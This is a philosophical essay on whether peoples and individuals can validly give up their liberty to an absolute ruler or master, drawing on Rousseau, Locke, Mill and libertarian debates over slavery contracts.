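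The remaining argument, about children, is better than these four. But the obvious objection is that all children are born under laws they never accepted, and Rousseau's answer depends on his view of what a people is.

### How a people comes to exist

Rousseau points out that if a people can give itself to a king, it must already be a people. The gift is a public act, which its members have to discuss and vote on, so something must already have made them into a body that can vote. Majority rule cannot have done this by itself, because a majority can bind everyone else only if everyone once agreed that it should. Without that agreement, he asks, what right would a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't?

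That first unanimous agreement is the social contract, by which each person puts himself and his powers under the direction of the general will. The general will is what citizens want when they consider what would be good for them as a body, under laws that apply to everyone alike. It can differ from the sum of what each wants for himself, and a people can be mistaken about it. Rousseau calls the citizens the Sovereign when they act together to make laws.

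Rousseau also describes the contract as "the total alienation of each associate", which sounds like what he has just said nobody can do. He answers that everyone joins on the same terms. Each member gets the same right over the others that he gives them over himself, so nobody has a master. In book II, Rousseau even denies that individuals really renounce anything. He says they exchange a precarious independence for a secure liberty, and give up only what the community needs to control.

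This protects citizens less than it seems to, because the Sovereign alone decides what the community needs. Rousseau's safeguard is that laws must be general, so the Sovereign may not burden one subject more than another. A citizen who is always outvoted may still feel that he has a master, but he keeps his vote in the body that rules him, and its laws also bind the majority.

### Why the promise undoes the people

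In book I, chapter 7, Rousseau says that a people can never bind itself to give away part of itself or to submit to another Sovereign. The social contract is what makes it a people, so breaking that contract would be "self-annihilation", and something that no longer exists cannot create an obligation. The chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, which opens book II, explains why simply promising to obey would break it. Put together, the argument runs:

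1. A people is a body of citizens who make their own laws through the general will.
2. They can appoint someone to carry out their will, but nobody else can will on their behalf.
3. If they promise simply to obey a ruler, they stop deciding what their laws will be.
4. So the promise itself dissolves the people.
5. The ruler then has no people bound to obey him, only individuals whom he can force.

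The last step draws on a later chapter, where Rousseau says that if a government usurps sovereign power, citizens recover their natural liberty and are "forced, but not bound, to obey".

According to Rousseau, a people may say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but it cannot say that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. Suppose that twelve jurors promise before a trial to return whatever verdict the judge wants. There are still twelve people in the jury box, and they may even return the right verdict, but the defendant can fairly complain that no jury tried him. He would have no such complaint if they had heard the evidence, listened to the judge's opinion and agreed with it.

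Rousseau's first reason is that it is "absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". This can't be right as it stands, since anyone who promises to repay a loan binds their future will, and Rousseau himself lets peoples make agreements with outsiders. His other reason is that an individual's will tends to favour some people over others, whereas the general will tends towards equality. The two may agree for a while, but nothing guarantees that this will last. This is a good reason to distrust a king, but a weaker one if the ruler reliably wants the common good.

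Rousseau has a better answer for such a ruler in his chapter on the legislator, who drafts a people's first laws. Ideally, he says, this would be a superior intelligence that understood all human passions and felt none of them, and whose happiness did not depend on ours but who still cared about it. It is hard to imagine a better candidate for absolute power. But Rousseau lets the legislator only propose laws. The people cannot give up the right to pass them "even if it wishes", because only a free vote can establish whether someone else's will agrees with the general will. He cites the decemvirs, the officials who drew up laws for Rome, who told the Romans that no proposal could become law without their consent. (The decemvirs later tried to hold on to power by forbidding the assemblies to meet.)

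Grotius held that a people under an absolute king is still the same people, so he could reply that Rousseau's conclusion follows only from how Rousseau defines "a people". He might accept that the promise ends only a self-governing body, and ask what is wrong with that. Rousseau answers in step 5 that the ruler wanted a people that owed him obedience, and the promise cannot give him one.

That answer works only if nobody has made a separate promise. If each citizen also swore a personal oath to the ruler, each would still have given his word after the people dissolved. Rousseau considers a man who enslaves individuals one after another, and says that the result is a master and his slaves rather than a ruler and his people. But to show that those slaves owe their master nothing, he has to return to his arguments about individuals, which have gaps. A government could therefore get around his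 answer about peoples by wording the ballot paper as a personal oath.

The argument can also prove too much. In book III, Rousseau says that a people which lets others represent it "no longer exists", that any law it has not ratified in person is void, and that the English are free only while they are electing Parliament. By this standard, hardly any population is a people even before it votes to obey a ruler. Book II gives a milder test, by which a ruler's commands can pass for the general will as long as the people is free to oppose them and does not. Voters who can dismiss a parliament and get its laws repealed pass this test reasonably well, but subjects of a ruler they cannot remove fail it. The milder test seems better, and Rousseau himself relies on something like it when he condemns rulers who prevent anyone from speaking and claim that silence is consent.

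### Dissolving a people and giving it a master

In these chapters Rousseau denies that a people can give itself to a ruler, but two other passages seem to allow it, because in them he says that a people may harm itself and even end itself. In book II, chapter 12, he says that a people may always change its laws, however good they are, because if it chooses to harm itself, "who can have a right to stop it?" In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, the last chapter of book III, he says that a people can revoke any fundamental law, including the social contract. If all the citizens meet and agree to break the contract, they break it legitimately. He mentions Grotius's view that each man may renounce his membership of a state and leave, and says it would be absurd if all the citizens together could not do what each can do alone.

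The passage about self-harm is easier to explain, because Rousseau is discussing a people that replaces good laws with bad ones, and such a people can change them back. Also, an act can be invalid even if nobody has the right to stop it. Nobody may stop a man from signing a contract to sell the moon, but the buyer would not own it. Similarly, other countries might have no right to prevent a people from voting for a master, even though the vote would give him no authority. And if ninety citizens vote to enslave the other ten, the ninety are harming the ten, so this is not a case of a people harming itself.

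Rousseau holds that citizens can break the social contract and dissolve their people, but that they can't give it a master. When they dissolve it, they release one another from their obligations, and nobody acquires a new one. To give themselves a master, they would also have to create a duty to obey him. In book III, chapter 16, Rousseau writes that for the Sovereign to bind itself to obey a master "would be to return to absolute liberty". A vote to obey a master can therefore end the people, but it can't put anyone under his authority.

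This makes the passages consistent, but it has the odd consequence that a unanimous vote for a master is not entirely void, if a void act changes nobody's rights. The vote ends the duties that citizens owed one another under the contract. The ruler gains nothing, but judges and officers no longer have the old constitution to obey. The citizens would have to make a new contract, though they could do so immediately.

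The consequences are less clear if the vote is not unanimous. Rousseau speaks of citizens breaking the contract "of one accord", and says elsewhere that the social contract is the only law that by its nature needs everyone's consent. A majority gets its authority from the contract, so it can hardly use that authority to abolish the contract. If ninety out of a hundred vote for a master, the other ten owe him nothing. Perhaps the contract still stands and the ninety are violating it. But Rousseau also says that when someone violates the contract, everyone regains his original rights, in which case the ten may make a new contract without the ninety.

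The same distinction explains why a merger need not be subjection. East Germans became voters in the Federal Republic, so they joined its Sovereign and did not acquire a master. Rousseau would still have objected to the procedure, because a parliament made the decision. He also says that a people may establish a hereditary monarchy, but only as a provisional arrangement, with the king as its officer. Every regular assembly should open with separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. Even if a royal family won both votes for two hundred years, its power would still be only delegated.

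A people could try to avoid this objection by voting unanimously to dissolve itself on Monday, with each adult then swearing obedience to the ruler on Tuesday. The argument from the general will doesn't rule this out, because by Tuesday there is no Sovereign making a promise. To rule it out, Rousseau would need an argument that works even if adults can sign away their own freedom.

### The people who never agreed

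His argument about children is designed for this case, since it begins "Even if each man could alienate himself". It runs:

1. Each person's liberty belongs to that person, and nobody else may dispose of it.
2. Children are born free, so their liberty belongs to them.
3. Until they reach the age of reason, their father may accept terms on their behalf for their preservation and well-being, but he may not give them away irrevocably and without conditions.
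4. So parents cannot subject their children to a ruler for life.
5. An arbitrary government could therefore be legitimate only if every generation were able to accept or reject it.
6. But a government that every generation can reject is no longer arbitrary.

Locke had made much the same argument in §116 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, against writers who claimed that people are born subjects because their ancestors submitted. A man has to keep his own promises, but he "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". A grown son is as free as his father, who can no more give away the son's liberty than a stranger's. Locke adds that governments accept this. He says that a child born in France to English parents was not automatically a subject of the English king, since the child needed permission to enjoy a subject's privileges. The child was not a subject of the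 French king either, since his father could take him home. In Locke's view, people join a commonwealth one by one as they come of age. Because they never do it all together, they don't notice it and conclude that they were born subjects.

In 1776, Virginia's revolutionary convention put the principle into the first section of the *Virginia Declaration of Rights*, which lists rights to life, liberty and the means of acquiring property, of which people "cannot, by any compact, deprive or divest their posterity". The clause bars people only from giving away their descendants' rights, not their own, so it claims less than the word "unalienable" in the Declaration of Independence and is easier to defend. According to the National Constitution Center, Jefferson drew on the Virginia text when he drafted the Declaration, and other states borrowed its language for their constitutions.

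The convention's final text limits the clause to people who "enter into a state of society". Those words are missing from the version in ConSource's *First Draft of the Virginia Declaration of Rights*, under which men cannot deprive their posterity of these rights. The addition mattered in Virginia because the child of an enslaved mother was a slave from birth, and slaveholders could now claim that enslaved people had never entered their society and so were not covered. Rousseau makes no such exception, and says that to declare a slave's son a slave by birth is to declare "that he is not born a man".

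The argument limits even a unanimous vote. Imagine that every adult in a country votes for an irremovable ruler after a long and honest debate, and grant that they have all bound themselves for life. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the same number of people are born every year, that they all live to eighty, that nobody moves in or out, and that they can vote from eighteen. Then *t* years after the vote, for *t* up to 62, the share of adults who ever agreed to the ruler is

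(62 − *t*) / 62

The problem begins the day after the vote, when somebody who never agreed to the ruler turns eighteen. After thirty-one years, half of the adults have never agreed to him. After sixty-two years, nobody alive has, so the vote gives him no authority over anyone.

The argument holds even if the ruler is benevolent and pays well. Such a ruler might have something like a guardian's authority over the young, since a father may accept terms for his children's good. But a guardian's authority ends when the child grows up, however well he has used it.

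One objection is that every child is born under a constitution, borders and public debts that she never accepted. If her lack of consent voids the ruler's authority, it seems to void all of these too. Rousseau's milder test of consent offers an answer, because we can reasonably say that a generation accepts the constitution it inherits if it is free to amend it and doesn't. A ruler who can't be removed takes away that choice. This difference is partly one of degree, since a constitution that only a three-quarters majority can amend also takes away some of the choice, and the argument provides no threshold for how much is too much. Public debts differ from such rule because parents may spend their own property, even if this leaves their children poorer, but may not give away their children's liberty, which never belonged to them.

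A more serious difficulty is that both Locke and Rousseau think people can consent by staying where they are. Locke says a father may leave his son land on condition that the son joins the commonwealth, and that even someone travelling on the highway tacitly consents to obey the laws while he is there. Rousseau says that once a state exists, living in it counts as consent. So the adults might give the ruler all their land, which is theirs to give, and he could then tell each eighteen-year-old to accept him or leave.

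Locke would reply that a tacit obligation ends when a person gives up the land, and that he may then join another commonwealth or start one on unoccupied territory. Rousseau adds in a footnote that residence implies consent only in a free state, because elsewhere family, property or the lack of a refuge may keep people there. On both views, consent depends on a real chance to leave. Today, nearly all habitable land belongs to some state, so a young person can leave only if another country will take her. If one ruler governed the whole world, she could not leave at all, and we could infer nothing about her consent from the fact that she stayed.

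The argument also depends on there being children. It does not apply to a monastery in which every monk has vowed lifelong obedience to the abbot, since nobody is born there and newcomers take the vow themselves. The same would be true of a people that had stopped having children, once its youngest member had come of age and sworn obedience. For the same reason, the argument does not apply directly to a vote for extinction.

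## Does Mill's reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract apply to a vote?

Rousseau's best argument applies to the children of people who submit to a ruler, not to an adult who signs away only his own freedom. John Stuart Mill discusses such an adult in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The case is awkward for him because the book's main principle is that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for his own good, and a man who sells himself seems to harm nobody else. Yet Mill approves of the rule, which he finds in most civilised countries, that the sale is "null and void".

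He brings up slavery while discussing when people may get out of their agreements. Adults may arrange things that concern only themselves as they like, he says, and there is no difficulty as long as they all still want the arrangement. But people change their minds, so they often need to make binding engagements, and as a general rule they should keep them. The law makes exceptions, though. It does not hold people to engagements that violate the rights of third parties, and it sometimes releases a person from an engagement because it would injure him. Mill's extreme example of an injurious engagement is the slavery contract. His argument runs:

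1. We leave an adult's choices about his own life alone out of concern for his liberty. That he chose something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable, and he usually does best by choosing for himself.
2. A man who sells himself gives up all use of his liberty after that one act.
3. From then on, the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that he finds slavery endurable, because he cannot leave.
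4. So the reason for respecting his choices does not support keeping him in slavery.
5. So society should not hold him to the sale.

Mill ends with the slogan that the principle of freedom cannot require a person to be "free not to be free". Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990), an article on the slavery contract, takes its title from the phrase. The slogan is weak as an argument. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), objects that Mill fudges the meaning of "freedom" when he adds that it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate one's freedom. A person who is free to make contracts can use that freedom to give up all his others, just as a club can use its rules to vote itself out of existence. The best reply on Mill's behalf is that he does not need to show that freely giving up one's freedom is a contradiction. He is asking whether the reasons for protecting free choices also protect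 this one, and steps 1 to 4 are enough to answer that.

### Protecting a man from his own choice

Dworkin defines paternalism, roughly, as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. He thinks refusing to uphold a slavery contract is paternalism by this definition, and the only case of it that Mill accepts. He objects to Mill's use of step 3. The fact that a slave stays may be no evidence of what he wants, but the state is interfering with the choice he makes while he is still free, and he may be right that the sale is best for him. Dworkin thinks the better reason for stopping him is to preserve his liberty to make later choices. He generalizes this into what he calls a very narrow principle, that the state may act paternalistically only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned.

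The principle may justify much more than refusing to enforce slavery contracts. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, illustrates this with an example from Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*. Cigarettes and fried food shorten people's lives and so reduce the total freedom they enjoy, so the principle would give the state a reason to ban both. (It would give the same reason to ban suicide, which matters for a vote on extinction.) Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, adds that Mill never objects when people exchange some of their freedom for income or comfort.

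The principle also fails in a case where Mill's conclusion ought to hold. Feinberg points out that a humane master may let his slave do more than he could before the sale. In *Mill on consensual domination*, Lovett says Mill held that people are free simply to the extent that others do not interfere with them. If so, a slave whose master never interferes is free for as long as that lasts, and the sale may have made him freer. A rich and benevolent ruler could do the same for the citizens of a badly run democracy, so anyone who wants to use Mill against their vote to end it needs a different account of Mill's reason.

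### The day he wants to leave

Dworkin is thinking about the day the man signs, but Mill is discussing release from engagements, which nobody needs until he wants to leave. As Feinberg notes, the law's refusal to recognise the contract leaves people free to live as slaves in practice for as long as they are willing. It only denies the master a right to have the police bring the slave back.

This makes more sense of step 3. On the day the man runs away, the state has to choose between his decision years ago and his decision now. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, argues that a state which recognises slavery contracts cannot in practice tell willing slaves from unwilling ones, so it must either enforce all such contracts permanently or enforce none. Ten suggests that by enforcing them the state would help one person to harm another against his present will. Refusing to enforce them would then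 prevent harm to others, which falls under Mill's main principle, and would not be paternalistic. Ten admits that the case is not clear, because the slave once consented. We still have to weigh the harm to him against the disadvantages of releasing him, but the harm of perpetual slavery is very grave.

Dworkin himself quotes the passage that best supports this reading. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill says that we should presume people to be good judges of their own interests when they judge from present experience, but not when they decide beforehand and cannot reverse the decision "even after experience has condemned it".

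Riley points out that refusing to enforce slavery contracts works in practice as a ban, because no reasonable buyer will pay for a slave who may walk out. A drawback is that it stops even a man who wants to sell himself to benefit a good cause, which Feinberg thinks is no stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles. But to make such a sale possible, the state would have to hunt down runaways, return them in irons and prosecute anyone who helped them escape. Feinberg counts this as a reason to refuse enforcement that has nothing to do with protecting the slave from himself.

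### Whether courts could recognise good consent

Feinberg also returns to the worry that courts may never have good enough evidence that someone has freely consented to slavery. Since a mistake would enslave a person who never properly agreed, he suggests that it may be better to refuse a hundred people wrongly than to permit one wrongly. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant's consent is fully voluntary. If a wrongful permission is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a court should approve the sale only if

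*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be greater than 100/101, or just over 99 per cent. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) denies that consent to slavery must be involuntary or irrational. This does not answer Feinberg, who needs only the claim that we cannot reliably pick out the people whose consent is sound.

No polling station applies a test like this, and a secret ballot makes one almost impossible. Suppose ten million people vote for an irremovable ruler and 99 per cent of them understand what they are giving up. The other 100,000 lose their say just as permanently, and nobody can exempt them from the result the way a court can turn away a single applicant.

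Desperation makes the problem worse. Feinberg reports that Arneson compares slavery contracts to loans at extortionate interest, which people accept because the other side has a much stronger bargaining position. Feinberg doubts that this describes anyone who might sell himself in modern America, but it describes the Campanians well enough. Feinberg might accept the decision of a people that debated for years in peace and prosperity and then voted the same way three times, but Mill would not if the decision were still irrevocable.

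### Marriage, enlistment and vows

Courts usually have to enforce a contract only when someone has come to regret it, so an argument about people who want to get out seems to threaten contracts in general. Mill partly accepts this. He says that his reasons are "of far wider application" than slavery, but that they are limited by the necessities of life, which constantly require us to accept some restriction on our freedom. He thinks that perhaps every agreement should allow some way of backing out, except those about money or money's worth. A borrower who has to repay a loan loses some money but otherwise lives as he pleases, whereas someone who has to perform a personal service must put himself at another's disposal.

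The Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom Mill admired, had gone further. He held that promises of personal service should be legally binding only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to. Mill thinks this is too simple. A husband may have encouraged his wife to build her life around him, and they may have children, so he has moral obligations that he cannot ignore. But Mill does not think these should make much difference to the husband's legal freedom to leave. By this standard, a law that forbids all divorce is wrong, although a marriage between equals restricts far less of a person's life than slavery does. Mill even tolerates Mormon polygamy, which he describes as riveting the chains of half the community, because the women enter it voluntarily, but only on the condition that anyone dissatisfied can leave.

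Military enlistment ends after a few years, but states enforce it harshly while it lasts. *Bet On It Book Club* quotes the libertarian Murray Rothbard, who compares a soldier with an engineer who signs up for three years' work in Saudi Arabia and quits after a few months. The engineer may have behaved badly, but nobody will force him back to work, while a soldier who quits may go to prison as a deserter. Mill could defend the difference only by appealing to necessity, since an army whose men can leave during a battle protects no one, but that defence gets weaker as the term gets longer.

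A nun's vow of obedience lasts for life and covers nearly everything she does. Yet it raises little difficulty for Mill if the law lets her walk out of the convent. (He might worry about a town that shunned her for leaving, since he did not want public opinion to enforce slavery contracts either.)

So neither the amount of obedience nor its duration determines whether the law should enforce a contract. Ten suggests that the law could even enforce a "slavery" contract if it had to be renewed often and limited what the master could demand without the slave's current consent. A man might renew such a contract every month for forty years and spend his whole working life obeying, but he would never have to wait more than a month for his refusal to take effect. Mill doesn't say how long a wait is too long, and there is probably no single figure. The limit depends on how much of a person's life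 the agreement covers and how badly others would suffer if he could leave sooner.

Feinberg would let people bind themselves more tightly than Mill would. In an example he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates signs a document giving them to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, whatever he may say later. Years later he has lost his ideals and begs her to consent. Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, even if pity might justify breaking it, because a person who is free to dispose of his future must be able to settle it now. Mill can accept that result, since land is money's worth and the man himself remains free. But if the man had promised the peasants his own labour for life, Mill would let him leave, while Feinberg's principle would hold him to the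 promise. Feinberg would then need his other reasons, such as doubts about voluntariness, to explain why courts should not enforce it.

### From the slave to the voter

Much of Mill's argument applies to a vote for an irremovable ruler. Voters who can dismiss a government have regular chances to show whether they still find it endurable. Once they give up that power, the evidence stops. If nobody is protesting twenty years later, the people may be content or may see no point in protesting, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which. Enforcing the vote after people change their minds also requires police and soldiers, and Mill's argument gives them a reason to refuse.

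This holds even if every adult voted yes, so it covers a case that Rousseau's argument about the general will left open, in which a people dissolves itself and each adult then swears a personal oath to the ruler. Someone who later regrets the oath is in the same position as the runaway slave.

The case against enforcement is stronger when the vote is not unanimous, as most are not. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warns that "self-government" means the government "of each by all the rest", not of each person by himself, and that the will of the people is in practice the will of the majority, or of those who manage to pass for it. A yes vote may be evidence that the person who cast it expects to find the ruler endurable, but it is not evidence that her neighbour who voted no expects the same. Stopping the majority from subjecting him prevents harm to others, so the dispute over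 paternalism does not arise. People who lose ordinary elections also get a government they did not choose, but they can hope to win the next one.

Mill calls the slavery contract void, but his reasons mainly show that nobody should enforce it, not that the slave owes his master nothing. A few lines later, he says that anyone who has encouraged another person to rely on him takes on obligations to that person, which may be overridden but not ignored. Similarly, if a ruler paid off the national debt in return for permanent power, a people that removed him might well owe him the money, but it would not owe him obedience.

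One of Feinberg's examples seems to count against all this. He imagines the Canadian Parliament voting unanimously, under its own constitutional rules, to join the United States as the fifty-first state. The Soviet Union then threatens to intervene, the Commonwealth threatens a boycott and the United Nations condemns the plan, so Canada has to give it up. Feinberg thinks Canada could rightly complain that its autonomy had been violated, and he concludes that a sovereign can renounce its sovereignty without contradiction. He then draws the same conclusion about individuals.

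The example refutes the idea that giving up sovereignty is incoherent. But the Canadians would be joining a union in which they could vote, as the East Germans did, so they would not be accepting a master, even if Canada could never leave. To test Mill's argument, we would have to imagine Canada voting to become a territory whose inhabitants could never vote again. Foreign threats might still be wrong in that case, but it would not follow that Canadian police should arrest anyone who later tried to hold an election.

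Peoples also bind themselves to different degrees. They often do so through treaties, constitutions that are hard to amend, and central banks that elected politicians cannot overrule. Dworkin mentions an electorate that tells its representatives to raise taxes, knowing that it will resent paying them. He compares this to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. These arrangements cover limited subjects or come to an end, and voters keep other ways of making themselves heard. Riley takes Mill to favour clauses that end treaties, marriage contracts and employment contracts after a fixed period unless the parties renegotiate them. A vote that gives a ruler every power of government for ever has no limit of subject or time, and it leaves voters no other way of making themselves heard.

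### The good despot

None of this shows that an irremovable ruler would do harm. Mill discusses a ruler who seems to do none in chapter III of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacks the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. To do the job well, he says, such a despot would have to know what was happening in every district of the country and choose able people to run it all, which is more than any human being could manage. Mill then supposes that the despot can do it anyway, so that one man of superhuman ability manages all the affairs of a passive people. A sufficiently capable AI system might one day fill that role better than any king.

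Mill thinks that under a good despot, hardly anyone except a few scholars would make the effort to think about questions on which their opinion had no effect. People would also stop caring about a country for which they could do nothing. They would retreat into their private interests and accept whatever the government did as they accept the weather. Mill even considers a good despot more harmful than a bad one in a civilised country, because comfort saps people's energies faster than oppression does. He claims that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius.

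*On Liberty* contains a smaller version of the same argument. Mill says that ordinary people should often do things for themselves even when officials would do them better, because doing so exercises their judgment and accustoms them to managing common interests. He gives juries, local government and voluntary associations as examples. He also argues that if the state ran everything, more skilled administrators would make the danger greater, since the rest of the community would look to them for direction in everything.

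These claims about how people develop need evidence, and Mill's is mostly historical. He points to countries where political freedom did not last because it had no basis in local self-government, and he credits the courts and assemblies of Athens with raising the intelligence of the average citizen. The examples are suggestive, but they do not isolate the cause. Athens also had trade, an empire and slaves to do much of the work. Capable citizens may also be the reason a country keeps its juries and councils, rather than the result.

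It is also unclear how much people learn from voting. A woman who votes every four years, runs a business and brings up children probably gets most of her practice in judgment outside politics. A good despot could let her go on doing those things, and might also keep the juries and town councils.

Mill has a reply that depends less on psychology. If the despot also permits a free press and open discussion, people will form opinions about how he governs, and sooner or later most of them will disagree with him. If he gives way, he becomes something like a constitutional king rather than a despot. Otherwise, he must suppress the opposition or rule people permanently hostile to him. A ruler of superhuman ability might avoid this choice by persuading nearly everyone every time. But his subjects could not remove him if persuasion failed, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they still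 accepted his rule.

Even with better evidence, the argument about development would show only that a people should not vote for a good despot. It would not show that the vote is invalid, since people often make valid choices that stunt them. The argument bears on validity indirectly, because people who have not managed their common affairs for a generation may no longer know how. A grant of power that they could legally revoke would then be very hard to revoke in practice, and Mill's objection to irrevocable bargains would begin to apply.

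Mill does accept despotism over some people. His principle of liberty excludes children and what he calls backward states of society, where he thinks people cannot yet improve through free and equal discussion. He also worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India without its inhabitants' consent. Mill's test, as Ten explains, is whether people can improve through discussion, and he sets the standard low enough that he thinks every nation he is concerned with met it long ago. The test does not compare people with their ruler, so it does not support an admirer of the superhuman ruler who argues that we are all children compared with him.

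Mill also excuses temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies, as free nations in the ancient world sometimes chose to give one man absolute power. The term must be strictly limited, and the dictator must use all his power to remove whatever prevents the nation from being free. Mill's examples are Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene, who is said to have stepped down after ten years. The decemvirs of Rome also took office for a fixed term, but tried to stay after it ended. On Mill's view of engagements, the vote that appointed them gave nobody a reason to obey them after that point. A dictator who uses his term to make the people less fit to govern themselves loses Mill's excuse even before the term ends.

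## What follows if people own themselves and may sell themselves?

Mill thinks courts should not enforce a contract to become a slave, but some libertarians think they should. These libertarians start from self-ownership, the view that each person has the rights over himself that an owner has over a thing. Owners can normally rent, mortgage or sell what they own. Locke could deny that people may sell themselves to a despot because he thought their lives belonged to God. Olsthoorn argues that if we drop that premise but still treat rights over oneself as property, people could still sell themselves, because owners can in principle transfer their property.

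In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argues that others may not cross a person's moral boundary without his consent, but that he may consent to anything. He may do whatever he likes to himself, or let someone else do it, unless he has acquired an obligation to a third party not to. When Nozick asks whether a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery, he answers, "I believe that it would". It would also let him bind himself permanently never to make such a sale. Nozick gives little argument for this answer and notes that other writers disagree. His claim about consent is enough to support it without a premise of self-ownership, though many readers think he explicitly centres his theory on self-ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* trace that reading mainly to the philosopher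 G. A. Cohen.

The economist Walter Block, in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* (2003), defends slavery contracts at length. He imagines a poor man whose child has a deadly disease that can be cured for a million dollars. A rich man will pay if the father becomes his slave, whom he may order about or even kill as he likes. The father is willing because he cares more about his child's life than his own. But if his right to liberty is inalienable, he could run away the next day and the police would protect him. The rich man knows this and doesn't pay, so the child goes without the cure.

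Block concludes that if I cannot sell something, then to that extent I do not own it. The father's right also starts to look like a duty, because he must keep his liberty whether or not he wants it. Feinberg's distinction between waiving a right and alienating it answers part of this complaint. The father has no duty to use his liberty, and may obey the rich man every day for the rest of his life. But he cannot guarantee that he will, and the rich man would be paying for that guarantee. So inalienability can seriously disadvantage the person who holds the right.

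People can own something without having every right over it. The owner of a listed building may not demolish it, and a worker may own a pension that she cannot sell. A libertarian could therefore define self-ownership so that it excludes the power to sell oneself, but Olsthoorn reports that critics call this ad hoc. It does seem ad hoc without an independent reason for the limit, which several libertarians have tried to provide.

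### Can a person hand over his will?

Murray Rothbard, an economist and one of the main theorists of modern libertarianism, thought that nobody can sell himself because nobody can get rid of his own will. The argument, as Block quotes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's control over his body and will is inalienable, and he may always change his mind later.
2. So when he promises lifelong obedience, he transfers no title to anything.
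3. A promise that transfers no title is a mere promise, which courts should not enforce.
4. So courts should not enforce a promise of lifelong obedience.

In Rothbard's example, Smith agrees to obey every order of the Jones Corporation for the rest of his life and later decides to leave. Rothbard would let him go, though he accepts that Smith may be morally obliged to keep his word.

Block replies that a man could get rid of his will by having a lobotomy. He also mentions another libertarian, Stephan Kinsella, who suggests that someone may one day invent a "zombie" pill with the same effect. Block's better reply is that the will is irrelevant, because the dispute is about who may use force against the slave's body. A prisoner still has a will, but his jailer may lock him up. A horse also has a will that no seller can deliver, but people still buy and sell horses. The buyer gets the right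 to make the horse go where it doesn't want to go. Rothbard needs to show that a person cannot give anyone a right like this over himself, and the fact that a person keeps his will doesn't show it.

In *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property* (2025), Block defends Rothbard's theory of property and accuses a critic of confusing ownership with control. Rothbard seems to make the same mistake in his argument about the will. He argues that because a person will always control his own body, he cannot give away the right to control it.

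Rothbard also calls voluntary slavery a contradiction, because a labourer who obeys willingly is not yet a slave, and once his master has to force him, his slavery is no longer voluntary. Block answers that it is still voluntary, because the slave took the money and agreed in advance that his master could whip him. They disagree about whether the slave's consent has to last, which was also the issue between Mill and his critics. Since Rothbard allows that the labourer may be morally obliged to stay, his argument is best read as showing that the contract is unenforceable, not that it is void.

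Block also argues from punishment. If a criminal can lose his right to liberty, he asks, why can't an innocent man give his away? George Smith, a libertarian who held that rights are inalienable, agreed that forfeiture is a kind of alienation, but concluded that even a killer keeps his right to life. Kinsella (2023), in *Inalienability and Punishment*, a reply to Smith first published in 1998–99, objects that Smith merely asserts that rights are inalienable. Kinsella points out that libertarians forbid only starting the use of force, which leaves room for force against an aggressor. Block's inference is also doubtful. A negligent driver can lose his licence but cannot sell it, so a right can be open to forfeiture but not to sale. Block admits that if forfeiture and alienation are separate, the argument from punishment proves nothing either way.

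### Orders that no master can give

The legal scholar Randy Barnett gave a different argument in a 1986 article on contract remedies. Suppose A agrees always to obey B, and B orders him to attack C. If the agreement binds A, then A violates B's rights by refusing and C's rights by obeying. Barnett thinks valid rights cannot conflict, so the agreement cannot bind A as it stands. His argument resembles Rousseau's point that nobody can promise away his duties, but it relies only on C's right not to be attacked, which every libertarian accepts.

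If this is right, no one can transfer unlimited obedience to another person, whatever a court might do. But Barnett grants that the argument does not rule out an agreement to obey lawful orders, and Block defends only slavery of that kind. Citing Locke's transfer principle, Block argues that the slave never had a right to attack a third party, so he could not have sold one to his master. The limit to lawful orders would protect a slave who could appeal to an independent court, but not a people whose ruler controls the judges.

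Barnett also argues that when someone breaks a contract, a court may order a seller to hand over a house he agreed to sell, but should only award money against a person who breaks a promise to work. A singer who walks out of an engagement may have to compensate the theatre, but the court would not force her to perform. This is a good rule, but it cannot show that her right to control her body is inalienable, because Barnett uses that claim to justify the rule. It also leaves her owing money, so her agreement was not simply void. Under this rule, the father in Block's example would owe the rich man money that he could never repay, and a rich man who foresaw this would still refuse to pay for the cure.

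### The hired criminal

David Ellerman, an American economist and philosopher, gives the example of an employer who hires a worker and a van, and later uses both to rob a bank. The van's owner knew nothing about the robbery and is innocent. The worker knowingly took part, so he is an accomplice even if he had agreed to obey every order. He cannot excuse himself by saying that he only hired out his services, as the owner hired out the van, and that the employer alone decided how to use them.

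Ellerman concludes that a person cannot transfer responsibility for his actions, so a contract that treats him as someone else's instrument describes something that never happens. In a collection of quotations on inalienability, Ellerman (2018) connects this idea with the Reformation doctrine that nobody can hand over his conscience. He finds it in Spinoza, who wrote that no one can give up his freedom of judgment, and in Hutcheson, who developed it into a theory of inalienable rights.

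Block thinks people can sell responsibility. A mob boss might buy a hit man's responsibility by agreeing to take the punishment if the police catch the hit man, and Block says the victim may not object as long as he gets what he is owed. Block imagines a machine that transfers a murderer's remaining years of life to his victim. The boss could take the hit man's place only if he had enough years left, so a boss of seventy-five could not stand in for a hit man of twenty-five. But Block concedes in a footnote that if the boss runs away, the hit man must pay the penalty himself. The deal therefore works like insurance for the hit man, who is still responsible.

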